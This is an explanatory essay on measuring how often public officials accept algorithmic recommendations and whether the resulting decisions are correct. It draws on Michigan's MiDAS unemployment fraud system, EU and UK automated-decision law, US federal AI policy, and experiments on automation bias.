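# Disclosing how often officials follow government AI, and how often the resulting decisions are right

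## What would agencies count, and what is automation bias?

Public agencies use software to propose decisions about people, such as whether to treat a benefit claim as fraudulent or release a defendant. An official then adopts the proposal, changes part of it or rejects it, and the agency can point to that official as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. Whether the safeguard works depends on how often officials follow the software and how often the resulting decisions are right, and an agency could record both. The usual worry is what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when there is good reason not to.

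In Michigan, the error rate of one such system came out only after the state had reviewed its old cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud, and then collected the money, if necessary by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which later heard a lawsuit by claimants, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* of December 2020. MiDAS ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied, and could not determine what anyone had intended. If a claimant failed to answer a questionnaire within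 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the rules treated her as having knowingly misled the agency. A claimant who did answer could still trigger a fraud finding by ticking certain multiple-choice options, even if she also indicated that any false statement was unintentional.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015. Reviewers first re-examined 22,427 of those decisions and overturned 20,965, according to the Associated Press (2017). People still quote the resulting 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies it to all of the more than 60,000 fraud findings from the period, but the agency's final count gives a lower rate. In August 2017 the agency reported, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), on 62,784 fraud findings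 that claimants had not appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of them by itself, and reviewers reversed 85 per cent of those. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases before an investigator took them up, and reviewers reversed 44 per cent of those. That makes about 44,000 reversals in all, or 70 per cent, the overall figure in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

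The gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't show how much value investigators added, because they may have received a different sort of case. More importantly, both percentages cover only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so they leave out flags that an investigator examined and dropped. The published totals would fit investigators who threw out three flags for every one they upheld, in which case the 44 per cent describes what got past fairly active screening. The same totals would also fit investigators who threw out almost none and approved nearly every flag.

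### One claim, from flag to correction

The court's opinion describes individual claims in enough detail to show what a fuller count would include. Michelle Davison applied for benefits in March 2014, saying that her employer had laid her off. The employer said she had quit. An agency employee opened an investigation on 7 October 2014, and the next day the agency mailed a fraud questionnaire to the address in Flint that Davison had given. She testified that she had probably moved by then, though her memory of the dates was poor. On 22 October, having received no reply, the agency mailed a determination against her to the same address. It came back as undeliverable on 11 November. On 29 December Davison phoned the agency to unlock her online account and gave a new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. On 15 January 2015 it issued another fraud determination and demanded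 $6,222 in benefits plus $740 in penalties. Davison said she learned of it only when the agency intercepted her federal tax refund. After the re-review she filed a late appeal, which she won on 8 May 2017.

An agency could have recorded what the official did with the recommendation in this case, whether the recommendation was right, and whether the final decision was right.

MiDAS's logic trees always answered an unanswered questionnaire with a finding of fraud, and staff who decided cases by hand applied the same trees. That answer was in effect a recommendation, although MiDAS did not label it as one. According to the agency's witness, an examiner made the findings against Davison. That was an acceptance, meaning that the official adopted the recommendation unchanged. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that officials accept. If the examiner had kept the demand for repayment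 but removed the accusation of fraud, that would have been a modification. Closing the case would have been a rejection. "Override" covers both modification and rejection, although some published figures count only rejections.

Davison's successful appeal means that, by the appeal's standard, the recommendation and the final decision were both wrong. When an official accepts a recommendation, it and the final decision are always both right or both wrong, so one can be right and the other wrong only when she overrides it.

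| | Official accepts | Official overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was right | Right decision | Wrong decision; a reluctance to trust algorithms is one possible cause |
| Recommendation was wrong | Wrong decision; automation bias is one possible cause | Official catches the error, and the decision is right if her replacement for it is right |

Outcome accuracy is the share of final decisions, across all four cells, that prove correct.

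None of this applies when software makes the decision without an official. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) distinguishes tools whose output is one input to a human decision, tools whose output is a default that stands unless a person overrides it, and tools that make the final decision themselves. No official was there to accept or override the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone, so an agency could publish an error rate for them but no acceptance rate. Defaults make acceptance hard to measure, because an official who never opens the file is counted as having accepted the recommendation.

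Agencies also need a standard for "correct". The reference decision is the answer that the scorer treats as right, such as an appeal ruling, a later event or a fresh review of the file. Michigan's re-review supplied tens of thousands of reference decisions, but the headline rates combine reversals made for different reasons. Halfway through the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454, and it gave its reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who had worked for part of it appeared to have earned money in weeks when she claimed benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and reviewers then reversed the finding unless the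 employer produced a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often failed to do. In another 15 per cent, the claimant supplied information that the agency had not had before. The wage-averaging reversals mean that the agency could not prove fraud by an acceptable method, whereas in the cases with new information the original investigator may have judged sensibly on the file she had.

The agency added in its final report that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. By that account, the right response to most of these recommendations was to modify them by keeping the overpayment finding and dropping the fraud finding. An agency that recorded only "accepted" and "rejected" would have had no category for that response.

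Using appeal rulings as the reference decision gives a different number. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the state Auditor General found judges had affirmed only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them. That was an early warning, well before the re-review. But it covered only people who appealed, and the other 92 per cent included cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency.

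### Automation bias and its opposite

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, describe automation bias as deferring to a system so much that the operator overlooks or ignores evidence that it is failing. An official makes what psychologists call an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice even though other information available to her contradicts it. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

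An official who wrongly accepts a recommendation shows the first form of automation bias only if something in the file contradicted it. By January 2015, Davison's file contained a returned letter and a new address, both of which suggested that she had not answered because the questions had never reached her. But the court found that the logic trees compelled a finding of fraud when a claimant did not respond, so the examiner may have been obeying her employer's rules rather than trusting a computer. A count of acceptances would not distinguish these two explanations, though they call for different remedies. Training might help if examiners trust the computer too much, but if the rules compel the finding, only changing them would help.

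Errors of omission are harder to find because they are among the cases that nobody looked at. Michigan's re-review covered only claims in which the agency had alleged fraud, so it did not count real fraud that staff missed among the claims MiDAS let through. To count those errors, an agency would have to check a sample of unflagged cases.

Zerilli and colleagues report that decades of research on human operators, largely from the engineering field of human factors, have found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and that it seems to get worse as automation improves. When they searched for reviews of AI in government, narrowing 514 records to 35 systematic reviews, they found surprisingly little about automation bias. They did find some evidence that officials selectively follow an algorithm when it confirms what they already suspected. Such an official would have a middling acceptance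 rate without using the tool as a check on her own judgment.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they outperform people. It can lead officials to reject good advice and make worse decisions. Coglianese and Lai stress that unaided officials are also inconsistent and biased, so a tool should be compared with the existing human process, not with perfection. Zerilli and colleagues argue that where a system clearly outperforms people, agencies should bar officials from interfering with its output, because their changes would make the results worse. They also caution against inferring attitudes from behaviour, since some officials distrust a tool but use it anyway, while others trust it but don't use it. An override rate measures only what officials do, and aversion is one possible explanation for it.

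Michigan had a similar argument before MiDAS went live. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too punitive for claimants, and it recommended that the agency change this culture. Some 44,000 fraud findings were later reversed, mostly for lack of intent, so the staff's reluctance now looks more like sound judgement. But nobody could have settled at the time whether staff were too reluctant, because there was no reference decision to compare theirs with.

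### Does a human review every output?

After August 2015, the agency said in a statement printed in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) that trained staff investigated, reviewed and decided every fraud case. Claimants' lawyers gave differing accounts. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center said in Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016) that the agency was still deciding fraud cases automatically, and that in dozens of hearings the official who had signed off admitted finding no basis for fraud. In Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), the attorney David Blanchard said he had heard conflicting answers about how far the agency had stopped using the computer. Another attorney, Mark Risk, said he was getting no new fraud cases.

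These people disagreed about a matter of fact, and the agency's own system held some of the evidence. MiDAS logged every change in a case's status, with the name of the employee who made it or the word "batch" if the system had made it automatically. In Davison's log, one entry from the relevant period is marked "batch" and the rest have employees' names. The agency's witness said that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against Kristen Mendyk, but her log marks each of the final status changes "batch", and they took place within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. (Mendyk later admitted the fraud in a settlement, so her case is evidence about who decided, not about whether the decision was wrong.) In Hyon Pak's case, an employee had to type his old handwritten answers into MiDAS and open the file. About four hours later, a change marked "batch" moved it from pending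 to closed. The contractors who had worked on MiDAS argued that human examiners had decided his case too.

"Human involvement" can mean anything from an investigation to data entry. A log of names and times can distinguish the two, but it can't show that the person thought about the case. To show that, an agency also needs to count how often reviewers changed the output and whether the outputs they changed were wrong. Suppose that reviewers sign off 1,000 recommendations without altering any, and an independent check then finds 400 of them wrong. The agency might truthfully say that a human reviewed every output, but the review would have corrected none of the errors. Whether reviewers think about the case can also matter in law. Zerilli and colleagues warn that British officials who follow a tool uncritically may be giving up a discretion that the law requires them to exercise.

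Such a count would have helped Michigan's managers. The same court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, records that the agency's director had the automatic decisions switched off because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. But another manager testified that he and a colleague had looked into an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and "did not find that to be the case". Neither manager was relying on a systematic check of decided cases.

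An acceptance rate alone would not have resolved this. If an agency announces that its officials adopt 97 per cent of recommendations, the tool may nearly always be right and the officials may agree with it after checking, or they may be signing whatever appears on the screen. The same rate is compatible with very different numbers of errors. The rate also depends on how much trouble it is to disagree. CSG had proposed that MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the examiner would have had to send a case to a manager for approval only if they decided against the system. Officials working under that rule might well have accepted nearly every recommendation, whatever they thought of it.

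## Why does the law care whether an official really decides?

In several legal systems, the rules an agency must follow depend on whether an official or a computer made the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and American federal policy adds safeguards where an AI system's output is a main reason for a decision. An agency can avoid some of these duties by showing that its officials decide for themselves. One way to check whether they do is to look at how often they accept the AI system's recommendations.

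### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) says the article applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Many welfare decisions have such an effect, since refusing someone a social benefit counts as a legal effect. An organisation may make a decision covered by the article only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it, and a public agency will usually need to rely on a law.

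A decision that an official signs without considering it can still count as "solely automated" under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, advised that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token review, for a decision to fall outside the article.

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the reach of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. On a narrow reading, SCHUFA had only calculated a number and the lender had made the decision. The court saw a risk that this reading would let companies circumvent Article 22, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It noted that a poor score "leads, in almost all cases, to the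 refusal" of the loan. Under the ruling, which the law firm Michalsons reproduces, calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

The judgment sets no threshold for what counts as drawing strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. The German court summarized this as "almost all cases" and gave no percentage.

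The ruling concerned a company that supplies scores and a lender that signs contracts, so it does not directly settle the case of a benefits agency whose staff use the agency's own fraud score. But its reasoning carries over fairly easily. If staff almost always refuse the people whom the score marks as risky, the agency will find it hard to argue that an official made the decision and the score was only preparation. A high acceptance rate would not prove that the decision "draws strongly" on the score, though, because officials can agree with a score without relying on it.

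The pattern that mattered in SCHUFA was also narrower than an overall acceptance rate, because it covered only poor scores. Suppose a tool recommends paying 900 claims and refusing 100. Officials accept 99 of the refusals but reject 99 of the recommendations to pay. A claimant whom the tool recommends refusing then has almost no chance of being paid, even though the overall acceptance rate of 90 per cent suggests a fair amount of independent judgement.

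If a court found that an agency's decisions were solely automated, they would not necessarily be unlawful, but the agency would need a law that authorised them. The SCHUFA case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a suitable exemption.

Courts can also look at how an agency organises its staff's work. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes an Austrian case in which several controls counted as evidence that a process was not solely automated. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely checking results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned. An agency could formally adopt all of these controls while its advisers still followed every recommendation, so figures on how often advisers accept recommendations would be a useful check on whether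 the controls worked.

A lot of money can depend on whether a person or a computer made a decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026, partly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions* by the CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority also said that computers had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. In Michigan, claimants' lawyers and the unemployment agency had a similar disagreement about whether fraud findings were automated.

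### The British regulator's advice

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), connected Article 22 to acceptance figures in a 2019 blog post, *Automated Decision Making*, by Binns and Gallo. They wrote that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it, and they wanted organisations to monitor how their reviewers behaved. According to Data Protection Report's summary of the post, the law might treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

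The same warning appears in the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, part of its guidance on AI. The guidance calls analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs "a key part" of monitoring risk. Reviewers may routinely agree with the system if they can show that they assessed each case. An agency with a high acceptance rate must therefore produce some other record of what its reviewers did. The ICO wants reviewers to be able to explain why they accepted an output as well as why they rejected one.

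The ICO also suggests that a reviewer who sees only the data the system used may not be contributing enough for the decision to count as hers. In Michelle Davison's case in Michigan, a reviewer could have weighed extra information such as the returned letter and the new address. The ICO also says that reviewers must feel confident that they can override the system without penalty. That advice is hard to reconcile with the rule CSG proposed in Michigan, which would have required examiners to get a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system.

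Agencies can't follow some of the ICO's advice without measuring accuracy. The ICO says training should give reviewers a sense of how often the system could be wrong, which an agency can do only if it has some idea of the error rate. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree with the AI. Since the organisation would know which outputs were wrong, it could count how many the reviewers caught.

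Parliament has since loosened the British rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Organisations may now make solely automated decisions with significant effects if they provide safeguards, but tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The ICO calls the new approach a "right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

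Public bodies still seem to have an incentive to put a human into the process, because the safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) apply only to solely automated decisions. Shoosmiths therefore seem to go too far in arguing that public bodies will no longer have the old incentive to add a human just to stay outside Article 22. The safeguards, set out in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), require the organisation to explain the particular decision to the person affected, let her put her side of the case, and give her a way to contest the decision and have a human review it. An agency that classes its decisions as human avoids this work. If its officials in fact sign whatever the tool recommends, a claimant loses the right to a human review under these provisions even though no human has properly considered her case. Other laws may still give her an appeal.

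The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), says that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". In 2024 only 1 per cent of British businesses that handled digital data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO infers from this that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But that follows only if the involvement is meaningful, and there is little evidence that it is. The assessment cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs, but it does not report how often the checks changed anything.

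### What the 2026 draft guidance would require

The most detailed British account of human involvement is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of its new guidance. The ICO says a reviewer should assess each decision while she can still affect the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations and consider the relevant data. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. On that view, the finding against Hyon Pak would not have been a human decision just because a Michigan employee entered his old answers into MiDAS.

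The ICO adds that organisations "should" keep a record of how the human took part. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice it expects, so an organisation without a record would not automatically be breaking the law. But it would have little evidence to give a regulator who asked why its reviewers agreed with nearly everything.

The draft is less clear about systems that follow fixed rules. It says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information in some way. A shop's payment system that rejects certain cards is just applying a choice that a person made earlier. But the ICO's existing AI guidance warns that simple "if-then" rules can still produce automated decisions. An agency with a system like MiDAS might argue that the people who wrote its rules had made the decision. The argument looks weak for MiDAS itself, since inferring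 from an unanswered letter that someone lied is a judgement about that person. It could be stronger for a tool that checks a claimant's age or savings against a fixed limit.

The ICO has not yet finalised this guidance. It consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026, according to its consultation page (ICO, 2026), and the previous version remains available until the new one is ready (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO also plans a statutory code on the subject, which it would take into account when enforcing the law. For the code, it was collecting evidence on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20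 to submit evidence* (2026).

### "A principal basis" in American policy

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which raises a similar question for American federal agencies. The memorandum calls an AI system "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant or legally binding effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the effects of such systems on privacy and civil rights, train the staff who use them, and let people appeal and give feedback. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

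Froude (2026), a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used human review to avoid the safeguards. She says several DHS tools were presumed high-impact under the memorandum, but DHS classified them otherwise because it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions. That reason doesn't quite address the memorandum's test. An official who weighs an AI output alongside one other piece of evidence does not fully rely on the output, but it may still be "a principal basis" for her decision.

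DHS gave a more specific reason for its Autonomous Surveillance Towers, made by the company Anduril. The towers scan camera images of the border, identify moving objects that are likely to be people, and alert agents. Froude quotes the department's explanation that the AI only alerts agents that something it was trained to recognise is there. This explanation has some merit, because spotting a person does not establish who they are or whether they may be there, and an agent still has to decide whether to stop or arrest them.

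Froude replies that the towers choose what to flag and what to ignore. Agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where DHS sends armed officers. Even an encounter with those officers can seriously affect a migrant. Her objection is strongest for the decision to send agents, because an arrest depends more on what they find when they arrive. DHS could help settle the matter by counting how many alerts agents dismiss without going out and how many patrols start with an alert. Froude doesn't cite either figure.

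She also argues more broadly that people cannot forget an AI system's output once they have read it, so it becomes part of the basis for what they do next, even if they believe they are judging independently. That may well be true, but by that standard almost every tool would be high-impact as soon as an official read its output. The memorandum's test is how much the output mattered. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU faced the same question about an output that came before the formal decision, and it looked at what usually happened to people with poor scores.

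### Monitoring acceptance and publishing it

An agency could follow all of this European and British advice without telling the public how often its officials accept recommendations. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people when they make solely automated decisions about them and give them meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied, Rijo reports. A claimant might learn why a system scored her as it did, but she would not learn how many other people's scores an official had changed.

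The ICO advises organisations to count acceptances and overrides for internal monitoring. It asks them to report the results of their testing to senior managers and "key stakeholders", but does not ask them to publish the figures. It also tells them to track how often reviewers reverse automated decisions after a complaint, so that they can fix the system. The American safeguards that Froude lists do not include publishing acceptance rates either, and the federal inventories of AI tools are a separate requirement.

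The Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, introduced in the House of Lords, would have gone further on records. According to Shoosmiths, it would have made authorities keep automatic logs, publish risk assessments and ensure that officials could challenge a system's output. The Lords passed it in February 2025, but Shoosmiths think it unlikely to progress without the government's support. People can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask a British authority for figures it already holds, though the authority may have grounds to refuse.

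Agencies have a reason not to volunteer their acceptance rates, because a claimant's lawyer could use a rate of 99 per cent to argue that the official's review was a formality and that the agency owed her client the safeguards for solely automated decisions. An agency worried about this might stop recording how often its staff accept the tool's recommendations, or press them to disagree more often. Officials could bring the rate down to 95 per cent by rejecting one in twenty recommendations at random, but if the tool was usually right, most of those rejections would be mistakes.

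## Do officials defer to algorithmic advice in experiments?

Researchers running an experiment can find out which recommendations were wrong and what people would have decided without them, which an agency rarely knows. In most of the experiments, algorithmic advice changes people's decisions, and in several, people are poor at noticing when it is wrong. The results differ on whether people defer to computers in particular, and in some experiments people would have done better by deferring more. The results differ partly because some researchers compare a computer's advice with a person's, some compare advice with no advice, and some look at what people do when the advice is wrong.

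### A computer's advice against a person's

Three survey experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, attributed to either an algorithm or an expert, together with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to an algorithm, and this was also true in the last experiment, where the participants were civil servants.

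Following an algorithm and an expert equally often doesn't quite show that the participants were free of automation bias. Someone who follows any adviser against the evidence would do the same. She still follows the algorithm when other information shows it is wrong, and the fact that she would have believed a colleague too doesn't make the person she is deciding about any better off.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also compared human and AI advice, but got a different result, in an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice, and could then change their answer. Both groups switched most often when the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm, especially a confident one, and least often when it supposedly came from a human analyst with low confidence.

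The results may differ because the Dutch participants saw contrary evidence, whereas the Americans had only their own first answer to set against the advice. The tasks also differed, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) names the type of task and how much of the work the system does as the two things that indicate whether people will comply too much or too little. Switching measures how much the advice influenced people, not whether they made an error, since people who switch to a right answer have used the advice well.

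### Advice that fits what people already think

The second Dutch experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Researchers use the term selective adherence for this tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it otherwise. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

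The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually alert to the danger. Civil servants elsewhere, or the same ones a few years later, might not be as careful.

In a related experiment, reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers advice from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Such officers will reject a bad recommendation if their own judgement is right, but if they make the same mistake as the tool, its recommendation will make them more confident in that mistake.

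The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a larger group of professionals, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

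About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals choosing between two applicants followed the AI in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. A coin toss would match the AI half the time. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

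Yet the AI substantially affected who was successful. Professionals without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while those using the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italian applicants. If an employer published only the 55 per cent figure, readers might well think its staff were ignoring the tool, even though it had reversed the direction of gender discrimination.

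Gaudeul and colleagues also say that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. That is weak evidence of selective adherence, because someone who prefers male applicants will often agree with a model that prefers men even if she never looks at its advice. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with no AI, which is evidence against selective adherence. If they had used the advice mainly to back up their prejudices, those preferences should have mattered more when they had advice.

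### Advice against no advice

The American computer scientists Green and Chen have run several experiments on risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or fail to repay a loan. In the first, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 members of the public to predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew, and some also saw a risk score.

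Among defendants who went on to cause no trouble, participants wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7 per cent without the score and 14.8 per cent with it. The error rate for the score alone was 10.1 per cent, so participants who saw it achieved only about two-fifths of the improvement they could have had by copying it.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing average predictions about the same defendant:

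influence = (prediction with the score − prediction without it) ÷ (score − prediction without it)

Suppose people put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent unaided, the score is 50 per cent, and people who see it say 42 per cent. They have moved 12 of the 20 points towards the score, so its influence is 0.6. A value of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, although participants matched the score exactly only 40.8 per cent of the time. This acceptance rate excludes cases in which people moved most of the way towards the score without matching it.

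The acceptance rate also hid a racial difference. Participants matched the score equally often for black and white defendants, but when they departed from it, they raised the risk above the score in 30 per cent of predictions about black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants. They seem to have done this partly by counting prior arrests and convictions that the score had already taken into account. To find such a pattern, an agency would have to record whether each override raised or lowered the predicted risk.

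Scores can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated participants' estimates of risk from the decisions based on them. The 2,140 participants, again members of the public, decided either whether to detain defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a score made their estimates more accurate, but it also changed how they acted on a given level of risk. In the loans task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial task, they reacted more sharply to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9 per cent.

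An agency could not detect this by checking whether its officials catch wrong scores, because the scores may be good. The officials have in effect adopted a stricter policy that nobody chose. Real judges may be prone to something similar. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. But the experiment couldn't establish whether the judges gave more weight to risk or revised their estimates of it.

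It is unclear how far results from the public carry over to officials. Green and Chen point out that judges have many of the same biases as everyone else. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies of judges that found confirmation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A score could therefore plausibly sway a judge, but these findings don't show by how much. Professionals can also respond to some scores and not others, which an average effect would conceal. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

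### Can people tell when the advice is wrong?

A human check is most useful if people rely on a tool when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested this with 1,156 members of the public who judged defendants and 732 who judged loan applicants. They presented the tool's score in five ways in each setting, which gave ten tests of whether people relied on it more when it was more accurate. People did so in one test and relied on it less when it was more accurate in three. The other six showed no clear relationship.

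Participants nevertheless made better predictions in the versions of the experiment where they copied the score more often. The score was better than they were on average, so copying it helped even though they couldn't tell its good predictions from its bad ones. A low acceptance rate in that experiment would therefore have been a sign of worse decisions.

Practice may not help much either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes their experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, cites a similar finding by Biermann and colleagues. But the Parliament Magazine article also notes that millions of users have easily spotted factual errors by chatbots, and that child welfare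 experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice. People may do better when they can check an answer against their own knowledge than when they must judge a forecast that nobody can yet verify.

Officials can err both by following algorithmic advice and by departing from it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that police overseeing an algorithm have followed its incorrect advice, while American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice and usually make things worse by doing so. In an experiment with caseworkers who help people obtain benefits such as food assistance, the caseworkers' accuracy at first rose with the accuracy of a language-model chatbot. It then levelled off while the chatbot's accuracy kept rising, so the caseworkers must have been disregarding some of its correct answers.

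### Which remedies work?

Green and Chen's second experiment is also one of the more useful tests of remedies, because it compared several on the same cases. The table shows how far each arrangement moved participants' accuracy from that of people without a score (0 per cent) towards that of the score alone (100 per cent).

| What participants did | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the score, then predicted | 46% | 68% |
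| Predicted, saw the score, then predicted again | 60% | 82% |
| Saw the score, predicted, then learned the real outcome | 1% | 33% |

Having participants make their own prediction before seeing the score worked best. It also narrowed a racial gap in the score's influence. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced predictions about black defendants more than predictions about white ones. That gap was 0.38 when participants just saw the score and 0.07 when they decided first. Accuracy in judging defendants improved only modestly, from 0.774 to 0.782 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An agency would have to weigh that improvement against the extra work of having officials decide every case twice.

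The poor result for feedback is surprising, since officials would seem to need to learn from outcomes. Green and Chen found that after the first case many participants started predicting 0 or 100 per cent, apparently because each outcome either happened or didn't. This doesn't show that feedback is harmful in general. A monthly summary of how often the tool and the official were each right might have a quite different effect. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no feedback to help them judge the AI or themselves.

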